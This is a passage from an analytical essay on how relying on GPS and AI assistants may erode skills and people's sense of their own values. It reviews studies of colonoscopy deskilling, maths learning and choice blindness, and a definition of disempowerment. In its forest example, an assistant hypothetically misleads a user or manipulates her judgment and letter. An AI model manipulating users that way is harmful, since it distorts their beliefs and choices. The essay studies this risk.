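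On one trip, a hunter went back for a sled he had left on an almost featureless plain two days earlier. He used a single hill on the horizon and the direction of the snowdrifts to find the approximate spot, and only then asked Aporta to check the GPS, which showed the sled 0.9 kilometres to the north. He had delegated the last kilometre to the GPS, but he could have found the sled without it by travelling in widening circles.

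In another case, an elder named Alianakuluk joined a search for an overdue traveller in a blizzard, led by a man following a GPS course. Alianakuluk knew that the straight course ran through ridges of broken ice and towards the floe edge, where the solid ice ends. He took the lead, steered by the snowdrifts, and brought the party to its destination. The GPS showed the destination correctly but had no data on the ice in between. A hunter who knew only how to follow the GPS might not have noticed the problem until he was in danger.

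At a meeting in 2001, the elders told Aporta that they admired the GPS receiver but worried that it could break, that younger people would not learn what earlier generations had known, and that inexperienced hunters would follow a straight line onto thin ice. Alianakuluk also said that people were abandoning their "Inukness". Apart from the danger, he regretted the loss of a way of knowing the land that had been part of being Inuit. The published article, in a passage O'Connor quotes, describes a GPS receiver's answer as one that "required no involvement of the traveler with the environment".

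GPS is only partly to blame for this. Snowmobiles had already made travel too fast and noisy for much teaching along the way. Hunters with jobs had to go out at weekends whatever the weather, and GPS made that safer. The local research centre built a GPS course around traditional knowledge, hoping that young people who liked the device would become interested in the older methods. Aporta and Higgs reject the claim that GPS users are always less engaged with the land, and decline to judge how much the loss matters to the Inuit.

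Still, Igloolik shows that how much people lose when they lose a skill depends on what else they use it for. Finding the way in Montreal is mostly a means of getting somewhere, but in Igloolik it was also how people learned about ice and weather, how older men taught younger ones, and part of what people thought it meant to live well.

### Why the city driver has little to worry about

Ordinary GPS use is a mild case of losing a skill, for four reasons. The driver chooses the destination, the device does one narrow job, its failures are usually obvious, and people can relearn the skill or leave it to a few who keep it up. The table compares the city driver with the Igloolik hunter and with someone using a general AI assistant.

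| Feature | GPS in a city | GPS on sea ice | General AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal | The driver | The hunter | The user, unless the user asks the assistant to |
| How much the tool does | Finds routes | Finds routes, but replaces occasions for learning about ice and weather | Almost any mental work |
| When a failure shows | Usually within minutes | Sometimes too late | Sometimes at once, sometimes never |
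| Getting the skill back | Practice, a paper map or a passer-by | Years of travel with people who know the land | Depends on the skill |

Even at sea, failures are not always obvious. Michigan Public (2016) reported that a Navy ship had run aground in the previous decade partly because of problems with its electronic navigation system. In Igloolik, relearning traditional wayfinding depends on the teachers, and by O'Connor's account, many of the residents who knew most about it were in their seventies or eighties.

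A GPS receiver gives no directions until someone enters a destination, but an AI assistant will respond to "what should I do?" even if the user hasn't stated a goal.

An AI assistant can also take over many kinds of work. A driver who never reads a map still practises arithmetic, writing and argument elsewhere. Someone who hands all of these to an assistant may lose practice in several skills at once, including those needed to check its work.

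Some failures, such as a program crashing, are obvious, but a weak argument can pass for a strong one if it is well written. Shaw and Nave's participants were confident even when using a faulty assistant.

The most reassuring thing about losing an ordinary skill is that it can be relearned. An adult who has forgotten how to divide fractions can learn it again from a school textbook, and a country needs only some people who can do tax accounts by hand. This is little comfort when the skill is working out what one wants from a marriage, because nobody else can preserve that ability on one's behalf.

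### When an existing skill declines

AI help can harm unaided performance in at least three ways. People may get worse at a skill they already had, never learn a new one, or give up sooner when working alone. Any of these can cause a low score on a test without AI, so telling them apart depends on how the study was designed.

The most direct evidence of decline comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

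Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced such a system. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors performed 1,443 of these examinations and that their detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

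These doctors already had the skill, and the outcome matters to patients. But nobody assigned doctors or patients to AI at random, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or the season may have mattered. Doctors may also have begun to choose which patients to examine without AI, leaving a group with less to find. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a fifth of their detection rate. They may have kept the skill but become less watchful after getting used to AI help. If so, the rate could recover within days of permanently removing the AI, whereas a lost skill would need retraining. We can't tell from the study whether the doctors lost the skill or became less watchful.

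The review found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study, so for now the result is best treated as a serious warning that needs a randomised test.

One experiment looked for an effect on broader abilities and did not find one. Benítez, Ceballos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency Without Cognitive Change*, randomly assigned 30 adults to do puzzles, reading exercises and other tasks with or without ChatGPT, twice a week for four weeks. Those with ChatGPT were more accurate or faster on several of the tasks. But the two groups' scores on standard tests of problem solving and verbal comprehension, taken before and after the four weeks, changed by similar amounts.

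This is weak evidence that AI does no harm. With 15 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large difference. The tests also measured general abilities such as vocabulary, which adults are unlikely to lose in eight sessions of an hour or less. Someone could lose a good deal of skill at a particular job and still score just as well on a vocabulary test.

### When a skill never forms

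Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school pupils, who practised mathematics and then sat an exam without help. Some practised with an unrestricted GPT-4 assistant, some with a version that gave hints instead of full solutions, and some without AI.

The pupils with the unrestricted assistant did better during practice but worse in the exam than those who had never had AI. According to *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), most practice conversations with that assistant included at least one request for a solution, and the pupils did not notice that they had learned less. The same paper reports that the version that gave hints prevented the loss, while *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports that it only partly reduced it. In either case, pupils who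 had used the hint version did not end up ahead of those who had practised alone.

The likely explanation is that people learn to solve problems by working through them. A pupil who reads a finished solution may follow every line and still be unable to produce one. This also explains why the pupils misjudged their progress, because understanding a solution feels much like being able to find it.

But AI help does not always have this effect. Maier and colleagues also cite a study in which an AI tutor built on good teaching practice outperformed active learning in class, and another in which AI hints produced gains similar to those from a human tutor's hints. A review of studies on computer programming found that AI raised productivity but had no significant effect on learning. Whether learners still do the part of the work that the exercise was meant to teach seems to matter more than whether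 they have an assistant.

Failing to learn a skill is harder to reverse than it may look, because a pupil who never learned it has no earlier ability to compare with. The Polish doctors can at least remember what it was like to examine a patient unaided, and may notice that they have become slower or less sure.

### Giving up sooner

Liu and colleagues tested whether AI help also makes people less willing to keep trying. They recruited 1,222 adults online for three experiments. In each, some people worked on problems with a GPT-5 assistant in a sidebar. The assistant had the solution to each problem and would give it to anyone who typed "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. A comparison group did all the same problems without AI. Everyone could skip problems, and there was no penalty for wrong answers, so a skip suggests that a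 person did not want to try.

The table shows what people did on the last three problems, when nobody had AI.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after having AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after having AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

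Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in their first experiment. They excluded people who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, to make sure everyone could handle basic fractions. But people with AI could pass this check by copying answers. The check removed about a quarter of the comparison group and only 3% of the AI group, so the AI group probably contained more people who were bad at fractions to begin with.

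The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before introducing the AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the gap in skipping shrank from 9 points to 3 and was no longer statistically significant. This experiment was the largest of the three and the better designed of the two on fractions, so the claim about lower performance is better supported than the claim about giving up. The reading experiment did find a significant difference in skipping, but with far fewer people.

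How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the comparison group. People chose how to use the assistant, so this does not prove that asking for answers caused the difference. Both kinds of users had similar scores before the experiment, which rules out a difference in initial skill. But people who wanted to get the task over with may have both asked for answers and skipped problems.

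The AI group may have scored lower because they missed a chance to refresh an old skill, not because fifteen minutes with an assistant damaged it. Many of them had copied the answers, while the comparison group had just worked through eleven or twelve fraction problems on their own. Adults who hadn't divided a fraction since school would benefit from that practice.

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up. First, getting answers in seconds may change how long people expect a task to take, so that working alone feels harder. This would reinforce the loop in which lost practice makes help more attractive. Second, people who never struggle with a problem may not find out what they can do. A simpler possibility is that participants were annoyed when the researchers took the assistant away, and cared little about three fraction problems that didn't affect their pay. The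 experiments did not test which explanation is right, and nobody retested the participants, even an hour later.

Marcoccia and colleagues found that people with access to AI almost stopped declining to answer questions. Liu and colleagues found that people skipped more often after losing access to it. These results could both occur if an assistant makes people expect an answer to be available, so that they accept its answers while they have it and some stop looking for answers once it is gone.

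### Getting people to notice what they hand over

If an assistant gives only hints, learners can open another one in a new tab. Maier and colleagues left the assistant unrestricted and tried to influence how people used it. In August 2026, 704 adults in the UK practised ten fraction problems and then took a six-question test alone. One group had no AI. The others had an assistant that gave guidance by default and a complete answer only when asked.

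Some participants saw short feedback after each practice problem that described how they had used the assistant, explained what this meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice next time. The feedback did not tell them to ask for less help. Others earned points according to how much they did themselves. A correct answer earned 10 points if they had used no AI or asked only for guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. Another group got both the feedback and the points.

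| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the full answer | Test questions right without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | n/a | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points for effort | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Feedback reduced requests for full answers and raised test scores, but the evidence for both effects is fairly weak. Maier and colleagues registered their predictions in advance and used one-sided tests, which both results passed. Under the usual two-sided tests, each result would be borderline or just miss significance. The points scheme had no detectable effect on either outcome. People in that group used the assistant less overall, but when they used it, they asked for the full answer about as readily as before.

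About the same proportion of people asked for at least one full answer with feedback as without it. But after asking for one, people without feedback asked for another on the next problem 70% of the time, compared with 56% for people with feedback, so the feedback may work by interrupting a habit.

Maier and colleagues had expected AI access to lower test scores, as it had in Liu's experiments. The three-point difference between the no-AI and AI-only conditions was not significant. But the confidence interval was wide enough to include a harm as large as the one Liu and colleagues found in their second experiment, or a modest benefit.

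Maier and colleagues think their assistant did less harm because people had to ask explicitly for an answer, and fewer than 40% ever did. But Liu's participants also had to ask, though a single word was enough. Advance warning may have mattered as much. Maier and colleagues told people beforehand that they would take a test without AI, which gave them a reason to practise, while Liu's participants lost the assistant unexpectedly.

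This is encouraging for schools, where pupils usually know an exam is coming, but less so for the driver or the manager, who have no exam to prepare for.

### When the trade is worth it

A person can lose a skill and still be better off, because the tool may do more good when it works than the loss of skill does harm when the tool isn't working. Colonoscopy is one case where this trade-off can be quantified.

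In an illustrative example, a doctor without AI finds adenomas in 28 of every 100 examinations. With AI she finds them in 34. After relying on it for some time, she finds them in only 22 when the AI is missing. Let m be the share of examinations in which it is missing. Her average per 100 examinations is then

34 × (1 − m) + 22 × m = 34 − 12m

If she had never used AI, the figure would be 28. The two are equal when

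m = (34 − 28) / (34 − 22) = 0.5

So relying on the AI lowers her overall detection only if it is unavailable for more than half of her examinations. More generally, the break-even share of examinations without the AI is the gain from using it divided by the sum of that gain and the loss of unaided skill. Hospitals rarely lose a working system that often, so on these numbers the doctor should use it.

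The figures 28 and 22 are rounded from the Polish study, but 34 is invented. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review, reports that randomised trials have consistently found higher detection with AI, particularly of very small polyps. However, the introduction to *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* says that more recent studies of everyday practice have questioned the benefit. The result depends heavily on these inputs, as the next table shows.

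| Detection with AI | Detection without AI, after relying on it | Relying on AI loses if it is missing more than |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | 22 | 50% of the time |
| 30 | 22 | 25% |
| 34 | 26.4 (the smallest loss in the study's interval) | 79% |
| 34 | 17.5 (the largest loss) | 36% |
| 28 | 22 | 0% |

In the last row the AI adds nothing, so any loss of skill is pure cost.

The calculation also assumes that detection with AI stays at 34 while the doctor's own skill declines. Part of that 34 may come from the doctor, who catches things the system misses and dismisses its false alarms. If her detection rate with AI fell to 31 as her skill declined, the break-even point would drop from 50% to 33%.

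The colorectal screening review notes that nobody yet knows whether finding more tiny polyps reduces deaths from cancer. It also cites a 39% increase in the removal of hyperplastic polyps, which can put patients through unnecessary procedures and worry without preventing cancer.

The calculation changes for the Navy because failures may come at the worst times. An enemy who jams satellite signals will do it during a battle rather than on a quiet crossing. If each occasion without the tool matters five times as much as an ordinary one, the break-even point with the doctor's numbers drops from 50% to about 17%. If a failure could sink the ship, the skill may be worth keeping even though the tool almost never fails.

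People can also use AI for only part of their work. The doctor could do every tenth examination without AI, much as the illustrator might do every fourth tax return herself. If that were enough to keep her unaided rate at 28, she would find adenomas in 33.4 of every 100 examinations while the system was running, compared with 34 under full reliance. She would find more overall than under full reliance if the system were unavailable more than about 9% of the time. But one in ten is a guess at how much practice she needs, and the patients in those examinations would be more likely to have an adenoma missed. Practising on recorded examinations might avoid that risk.

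A hospital could instead keep a few doctors in regular unaided practice, who could take over or retrain the others if the tool failed. This would cost the hospital little, but it works only if there is time to call them. A patient halfway through an examination cannot wait for another doctor the way a ship can wait an hour for the one officer who can navigate by the stars.

Every study that tested people judged them against an external standard, such as whether they found the object at the end of a path, the value of a fraction, or an adenoma in the bowel. None of the studies measured people's values or whether they could still tell what mattered to them. The Polish doctors found fewer adenomas without AI, but nothing suggests that they had stopped wanting to find them.

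## The capacity to sense what one values

The Polish doctors presumably still knew what they were trying to do, even if their skill declined. A person might also lose the ability to tell which aims are really theirs. Sharma and colleagues call this ability valueception, the capacity to sense directly what matters to oneself. Suppose the man who asked about his partner reads the word "leave" and feels his stomach drop before he has weighed any reasons. If valueception exists, he has just used it. The feeling may mean that he wants to stay, but it could also be a fear of living alone.

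### Scheler and McGilchrist

The idea comes from the German philosopher Max Scheler (1874–1928). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Scheler* (2011), he thought people grasp value through feeling, as immediately as they see colours. Someone looking at an oak tree perceives that it is magnificent as well as green. His word for this, *Wertnehmung*, echoes *Wahrnehmung*, the ordinary German word for perception.

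Scheler also thought that values have a true order, which rises from pleasure through utility, vitality and culture to holiness. People feel this order in how long and how deeply something satisfies them. Someone who turns down more ice cream for her health puts vitality above pleasure. A cow may have different values for a Hindu and a rancher, but Scheler held that the order of the kinds of value is the same for both. Each person also has their own order of preference, which he called an ethos, so a person can get the true order wrong.

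The British psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist has revived the idea. His 2024 lecture *A Revolution in Thought?* connects Scheler's order with his own theory that the two halves of the brain attend to the world differently. He associates the left hemisphere with narrow attention to things a person can use, and therefore with pleasure and utility, and the right with beauty, goodness, truth and the sacred. He believes that values are not human inventions, but that people can ignore them until they wither away. Valueception does not depend on the theory about hemispheres.

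Scheler and McGilchrist use "valueception" to mean detecting value in the world. Sharma and colleagues cite McGilchrist but use the word to mean sensing what matters to oneself, and they treat values as personal. If a woman feels nothing in a cathedral, Scheler's view implies that she has missed something, whereas on the newer view she may have learned correctly that cathedrals don't matter to her. The newer meaning is the relevant one for the man and his assistant, and it doesn't require believing that value is part of the universe.

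McGilchrist also says in his lecture that, as an inexperienced psychiatrist, he often knew after an hour or so what a new patient needed to do, and told them. He came to think this was a mistake, because people do not act until they see the point for themselves, "from the inside". The man with the assistant did act, so he had either already seen the point or acted without seeing it.

### Rogers on losing touch with one's own valuing

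In *Toward a Modern Approach to Values* (1964), the psychologist Carl Rogers describes how people lose this capacity and get it back. Infants, he writes, know exactly what they like. They want milk when they are hungry and spit it out when they are full. Then they learn that love has conditions. A boy who enjoys pulling his sister's hair gets slapped and told that he is bad, and before long he says "Bad, bad boy" to himself as he pulls it. Rogers calls this introjection, or adopting someone else's value judgment as one's own.

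In another of his examples, a boy senses that his parents prize him more when he thinks of becoming a doctor than when he thinks of becoming an artist, and he comes to want above all to be a doctor. At college he keeps failing chemistry, although a counsellor assures him that he has the ability to pass. He realises only in counselling that his parents value medicine and he does not. If asked a year earlier, he would have said quite sincerely that he wanted to be a doctor, but his exam results were a better guide to what he valued.

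Rogers thought that people could recover the capacity to sense what they value. In therapy, the therapist takes the client seriously as a separate person and tries to understand what the client feels, and the client gradually starts to notice those feelings too. One man would put his head in his hands, ask himself what he was feeling, and wait quietly until he could tell. People who have recovered this capacity still listen to others. If a friend and two reviewers call a book disappointing, they expect to dislike it, but they don't make up their minds until they have read it.

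Rogers called his propositions "decidedly tentative hypotheses", and they rest mostly on his own experience as a therapist. He reports that clients tend to move towards the same values, including self-direction, openness and close relationships. He saw this in the United States, Holland, France and Japan, and with therapists of very different personalities. But therapists with different personalities can still share ideals, and a therapy built on openness may teach clients to value openness. Rogers also asks whether clients take over the therapist's values. The same doubt applies to someone whose values shift over months of conversation with an AI, since an observer may not be able to tell whether the person is recovering their own values or absorbing the AI's.

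### Sensing, stating, reasoning and acting

The student who kept failing chemistry could say what he valued and plan around it, yet he was wrong about what he valued. It therefore helps to separate four things people do with values, using the man and his partner as an example.

| | What the man does | How it can fail on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Feels dread or relief at the thought of leaving | He takes fear of being alone for love |
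| Stating | Says that loyalty matters to him | He repeats what his family always said |
| Reasoning | Works out what loyalty requires now | He draws the wrong conclusion from a value he does hold |
| Acting | Stays or goes | He knows that he wants to go and never packs |

The philosopher Eugene Gendlin, whose work Rogers draws on, thought that people usually tell researchers their "value-conclusions" (the second of these rows) and say little about the process that led to them (*Values and the Process of Experiencing*, 1967). An AI assistant that works from text has the same problem. However well it reasons, it will be reasoning from the views of the man's family if those are what he typed.

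An assistant can also ask people questions about their values. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a language model interviews people about a difficult choice, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. When asked for their values, people might offer slogans such as "pro-life" or "pro-choice". The model asks what they would pay attention to when choosing the words of the reply, and they may answer that they would check whether it was kind or supportive. The method treats a value as something a person attends to when making a meaningful choice, which is closer to sensing a value than offering a slogan is.

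### Elliot

The best-known evidence that people can still reason well after losing the ability to make good choices comes from a patient whom the neurologist Antonio Damasio calls Elliot in *Descartes' Error* (1994). Surgeons had removed a brain tumour and the frontal-lobe tissue it had damaged. Elliot could still speak, remember and calculate as well as before, but at work he might spend a whole afternoon deciding whether to sort documents by date, size or relevance. He lost his job, went bankrupt after ignoring his friends' advice and putting all his savings into a business with a disreputable partner, and divorced twice.

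Elliot's IQ was in the superior range. One of Damasio's colleagues then gave him five tests of social and moral reasoning. He had to say, for instance, how someone who had broken a spouse's flower pot might keep the spouse from getting angry, and what might happen if a customer noticed that a bank teller had given out too much money. On four tests he did at least as well as healthy people. On the fifth, about moral dilemmas such as stealing a drug to save one's wife, his answers came close to the highest level, which only 11% of middle-class American men reach by age 36. After listing many sensible ways to handle one situation, he added: "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

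After looking at pictures of burning houses and people about to drown, Elliot said that subjects which once stirred strong emotions in him no longer did. Damasio sums up Elliot's predicament as "to know but not to feel". He suspected that Elliot could not give different options different values, so that none stood out.

*Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023) describes a patient known as EVR, who is almost certainly the same man. Choosing where to have dinner could take him hours. He discussed each restaurant's seating plan, menu and atmosphere, drove to each one to see how busy it was, and still couldn't decide. These details don't settle where to eat unless something about one of the restaurants appeals to the person choosing.

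Elliot's case is enough to disprove the claim that anyone who reasons well about moral and social questions can also run their own life well. So if a person can still argue skilfully about ethics after years of relying on an AI, that does not show that they can tell what matters to them.

It is much harder to say why Elliot failed. Damasio points out that four of the five tests did not require him to choose anything, and that real decisions unfold over time, as other people respond. He also acknowledges that Elliot may have had trouble keeping the options in mind long enough. Elliot was not always indecisive, since he chose his business partner despite clear warnings.

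Damasio reports the same combination of poor decisions and flat emotion in twelve patients with similar damage. Later group studies found milder problems. According to Messimeris and colleagues, such patients decide readily, though they sometimes choose slightly less consistently than other people. In one gambling task, the patients enjoyed winning money as much as anyone else did. Their preferences still form a coherent order but vary more from one occasion to the next, so this part of the brain may help keep preferences steady.

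These patients' emotional reactions seem weaker in some situations and stronger in others. *The role of social cognition in decision making*, a review, reports that they were more willing than other people to endorse pushing a man in front of a trolley to save others, which fits weaker emotion. But they also rejected unfair offers more often when playing for real money, which suggests a stronger reaction. Many findings in this area come from very few patients. Most studies of damage to this region describe single cases or groups of fewer than ten, according to *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, which tested 25 patients.

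Elliot's case therefore supports a distinction between reasoning about values and being moved by them. But a tumour destroyed part of his brain, so his case doesn't show whether a healthy person could lose the capacity to be moved by values through disuse.

### Evidence that people make up their preferences

All of this assumes that people have something to sense. Half a century of experiments gives reason to doubt it.

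In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets. In a typical pair, one bet gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both are worth just under $4 on average. Many people chose the safer bet, but named a higher price for the riskier one when asked what each was worth to them. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 people put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one.

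The usual explanation is that people who name a price start from the size of the prize, while people who choose look at the chance of winning. They may have no preference between the bets that is independent of how they are asked. Slovic later called this the construction of preference. If it applies to larger decisions, an assistant that asks the man "stay or leave?" could get a different answer from one that asks what he would give up to stay.

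Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces each and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at once. Including those they reported only afterwards, they detected at most 26%. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice the swap choice blindness.

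People missed the swap about as often when the two faces looked quite different. They explained choices they had never made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones. Some praised features that only the swapped face had. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they now held, so a trace of the first preference sometimes survived. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* reports that researchers have since extended the method beyond faces, and that many people miss the switch even when researchers account for how attentive and engaged they are.

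Thinking harder doesn't necessarily help. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Students who only rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts (an average correlation of 0.55). Students who first wrote down their reasons for liking or disliking each jam hardly agreed with them (0.11). Wilson and Schooler propose that people write down reasons that are easy to put into words, then adjust their liking to match.

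Agreeing with experts is an odd measure of whether someone knows what they like. A 1993 experiment by Wilson, Schooler and others measured satisfaction instead. Students chose a poster to take home, and those who had first analysed their reasons were less satisfied with it a few weeks later. This result helps the defender of valueception, because if reasoning led students away from the posters they would have been happier with, then the students who just picked one were responding to something real.

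### From shaky preferences to no authentic values

A sceptic could combine these findings into an argument that nobody has authentic values for an AI to displace:

1. People often construct a preference when someone asks for it.
2. They cannot reliably tell a preference they had before from one that the question, or a trick, has given them.
3. Values are like preferences in both respects.
4. A value judgment is authentic only if it fits values that the person already had.
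5. So no value judgment is authentic.

The experiments support the claim about construction, but mainly for choices that people had never considered and had little reason to care about, such as choosing between photographs of two strangers. The evidence also indicates only that construction happens often, whereas the conclusion requires that it always happens. The claim that people can't tell the difference is better supported, since most people missed most of the swaps.

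One could reply that values differ from preferences. Someone may have no fixed preference between two bets and still have cared about honesty for forty years. *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Milfont, Milojev and Sibley, 2016) provides some evidence for this. The study followed nearly 4,000 New Zealanders over three years, and people who ranked a value higher than other participants did at the start mostly still did so at the end.

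One weakness in the reply is that people can be wrong about their moral views as well as about faces. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people how far they agreed with statements about moral principles and current issues. A trick survey form then reversed the meaning of two statements. When asked to explain their answers, 69% of people accepted at least one reversed position as their own, and many argued for it coherently. This shows that people's stated views can be flexible, but it doesn't show that they would have acted on the reversed view.

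Stability is also a poor sign that a value is one's own. According to Rogers, the values people adopt from others are the rigid ones, because people never test them against experience. He describes mature valuing as "fluid" and always changing. The college student's ambition to become a doctor might have looked very stable on a yearly questionnaire. Lasting values give a judgment something to fit or fail to fit, but the person may still have adopted them from somebody else.

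A better sign may be whether people still regard a value as their own after learning where it came from. The student stopped regarding the ambition as his own once he saw that it was his parents who valued medicine. But a woman who realises that she got her honesty from her grandmother may be glad of it and keep it. Edelman and colleagues similarly distinguish changing one's values after reconsidering what is important, in a way one would endorse on reflection, from drifting because of pressure or manipulation. On this view, authenticity is a matter of degree, and values that began as someone else's can be authentic.

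The weakest premise is that a judgment has to fit values the person already had. People can also commit to new ones. Someone who has never thought about animals may visit a farm, decide that animal suffering matters, and live accordingly from then on. They constructed that value during the visit, and it is still theirs. The experiments do make it hard to believe that each person already has a complete set of true preferences, but it doesn't follow that nobody's values are their own.

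### Found or made

An older dispute, about whether people find values or make them, underlies this one. Scheler and McGilchrist think people find them in the world, and Rogers thinks they find them in their own reactions. Sharma and colleagues also write that each person has to discover their values for themselves. If the sceptic is right, people make their values, often quickly.

Edelman and colleagues take a position in between. They propose rules about what can count as a value without saying which values anyone should hold, much as a grammar allows many different sentences. On this approach, a person can improve a value by adding something it left out. Someone torn between honesty and tact might arrive at respect for the other person, and use it to decide when each should give way. People would then make their own values, but could do so well or badly. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge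 that the approach is still mostly theoretical.

Whether people find their values or make them affects what they risk by asking an AI. If they find them, they can check a bad answer against the values they already have, as they could check a wrong description of a painting by looking again. If they make them, they may have nothing to check the answer against, and it matters a great deal who shapes those values. A preference that forms during a conversation depends partly on that conversation, so the experiments that cast doubt on a hidden true self give more reason to worry about influence.

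Edelman and colleagues point out that after a long dialogue, it becomes hard to tell the preferences users would have reported themselves from suggestions they merely accepted. *AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) suggests that users can come to see AI-generated preferences as part of who they are. Some people might hardly notice this happening, given that the participants defended a face they had rejected a few seconds earlier.

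### Does the capacity fade with disuse?

A skill fades when people stop practising it. Valueception could fade in the same way only if it varies measurably between people and over time, and if practice maintains it. Asking an AI would also have to replace that practice rather than add to it. Finally, the decline would have to persist when the person went back to deciding alone, since otherwise they might just have stopped making the effort.

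No accepted measure of valueception exists. Sharma and colleagues considered studying valueception itself, but studied people's value judgments instead. Some writers think practice improves it. Pollock, in *What is valueception?*, compares it to an art expert's eye for paintings or a tennis coach's eye for how a player hits the ball. This is only an analogy, and those experts can find out when they are wrong, as a coach can by seeing where the ball lands.

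Charles Darwin believed that something like this had happened to him. According to Prospect's *Iain McGilchrist and the battle over the left-brain, right-brain theory* (2022), he loved poetry, music and art as a young man but began to lose all pleasure in poetry at about thirty. In old age he tried Shakespeare again and found it so dull that it nauseated him. He wrote that his mind had become a machine for grinding general laws out of facts. If he could live again, he said, he would read some poetry and hear some music every week, because use might have kept the "atrophied" parts of his brain active.

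Darwin was guessing about why he stopped enjoying poetry, and tastes also change with age and illness. His story also shows that enjoying something is different from valuing it, although the word "valueception" covers both. He still thought poetry mattered, or he would not have regretted losing his enjoyment of it.

It is also unclear whether asking an AI replaces the relevant practice. The man might otherwise have spent weeks finding out what he cared about, or he might have avoided the subject entirely. In a position paper, Gutoreva and colleagues argue that heavy reliance on AI could weaken independent judgment, and they blame delegation without clear boundaries more than the loss of skill itself, but they don't measure the effect. Apparently no published study has shown whether people who take value questions to an AI become worse at sensing what matters to them.

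In Rogers's account, infants can sense what they value before they have practised anything, and adults lose touch with this capacity because they want approval. This suggests that disuse may be the wrong explanation altogether. If disuse is the cause, any AI assistant that settles value questions for people should do harm, however coldly it answers. If the desire for approval is the cause, an assistant's effect depends largely on whether users want to please it or hear its praise, and one that listened patiently without judging might help, as a therapist can. However, Rogers had in mind a listener who values the person, which is different from agreeing with whatever the person types.

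## Defining disempowerment by beliefs, value judgments and actions

Sharma and colleagues wanted a definition of disempowerment that they could apply to records of real conversations, so they defined it by what happens to a person and not by a capacity such as valueception. A person counts as situationally disempowered insofar as they

1. hold false beliefs about the world,
2. make value judgments that do not fit their own values, or
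3. act in ways that do not fit those values.

Actions that others take on a person's behalf, such as an email an assistant sends, also count. A conversation with an AI is disempowering to the extent that it moves the person in any of these directions. Sharma and colleagues chose the three because a failure in any one can lead people to do things they later regret.

The word "situational" narrows the idea. Sharma and colleagues hold that a person can be empowered within any situation, whether as a prisoner, a millionaire or a patient with a life-threatening illness. A prisoner is situationally empowered if he understands his sentence and spends his days in keeping with his values. A millionaire whose adviser lies to her about her investments is disempowered to some extent, despite her wealth. They chose this narrow sense because privacy restrictions limited them to single conversations, which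 reveal little about the rest of a person's life.

### The forest

The main example is a person deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead her to believe the land is degraded scrub when it is a forest with endangered species. Her beliefs would then be wrong, even if she reasoned sensibly from them.

Alternatively, she may know that the forest matters ecologically, but the conversation pushes her, without her noticing, into believing that economic needs should come first. Her value judgment then no longer fits her values, even though she has the facts right.

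Or she may know the facts and value the forest but have little time, so she asks the assistant to write her comment to the planning authority. If the comment misstates her position, whether by mistake or through manipulation, her action does not fit her values, even though her beliefs and judgment do.

Sharma and colleagues add that an assistant could also mislead her in the other direction by persuading her that scrub is precious forest, or could pressure a supporter of the development into opposing it. The definition therefore doesn't depend on whether anyone should build there.

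The definition is harder to apply when she changes her mind for a good reason. Suppose the assistant tells her about forty families in damp flats who would move into the new houses, and she decides they matter more than the trees. She ends up with the same opinion as the woman who gave in to pressure. If she already cared about such families, the new judgment fits her values. If she began to care about them during the conversation, the judgment may still be her own, as with the visitor who came to value animals after seeing a farm. The definition gives no way to tell these cases from pressure.

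The three kinds of failure can also overlap. A woman who loves forests but mistakes one for scrub may write a letter in favour of clearing it. The letter fits her values given what she believes, but it helps destroy something she cares about. Sharma and colleagues would call this a failure of belief, because they say a person can judge and act authentically while having a badly distorted picture of the world.

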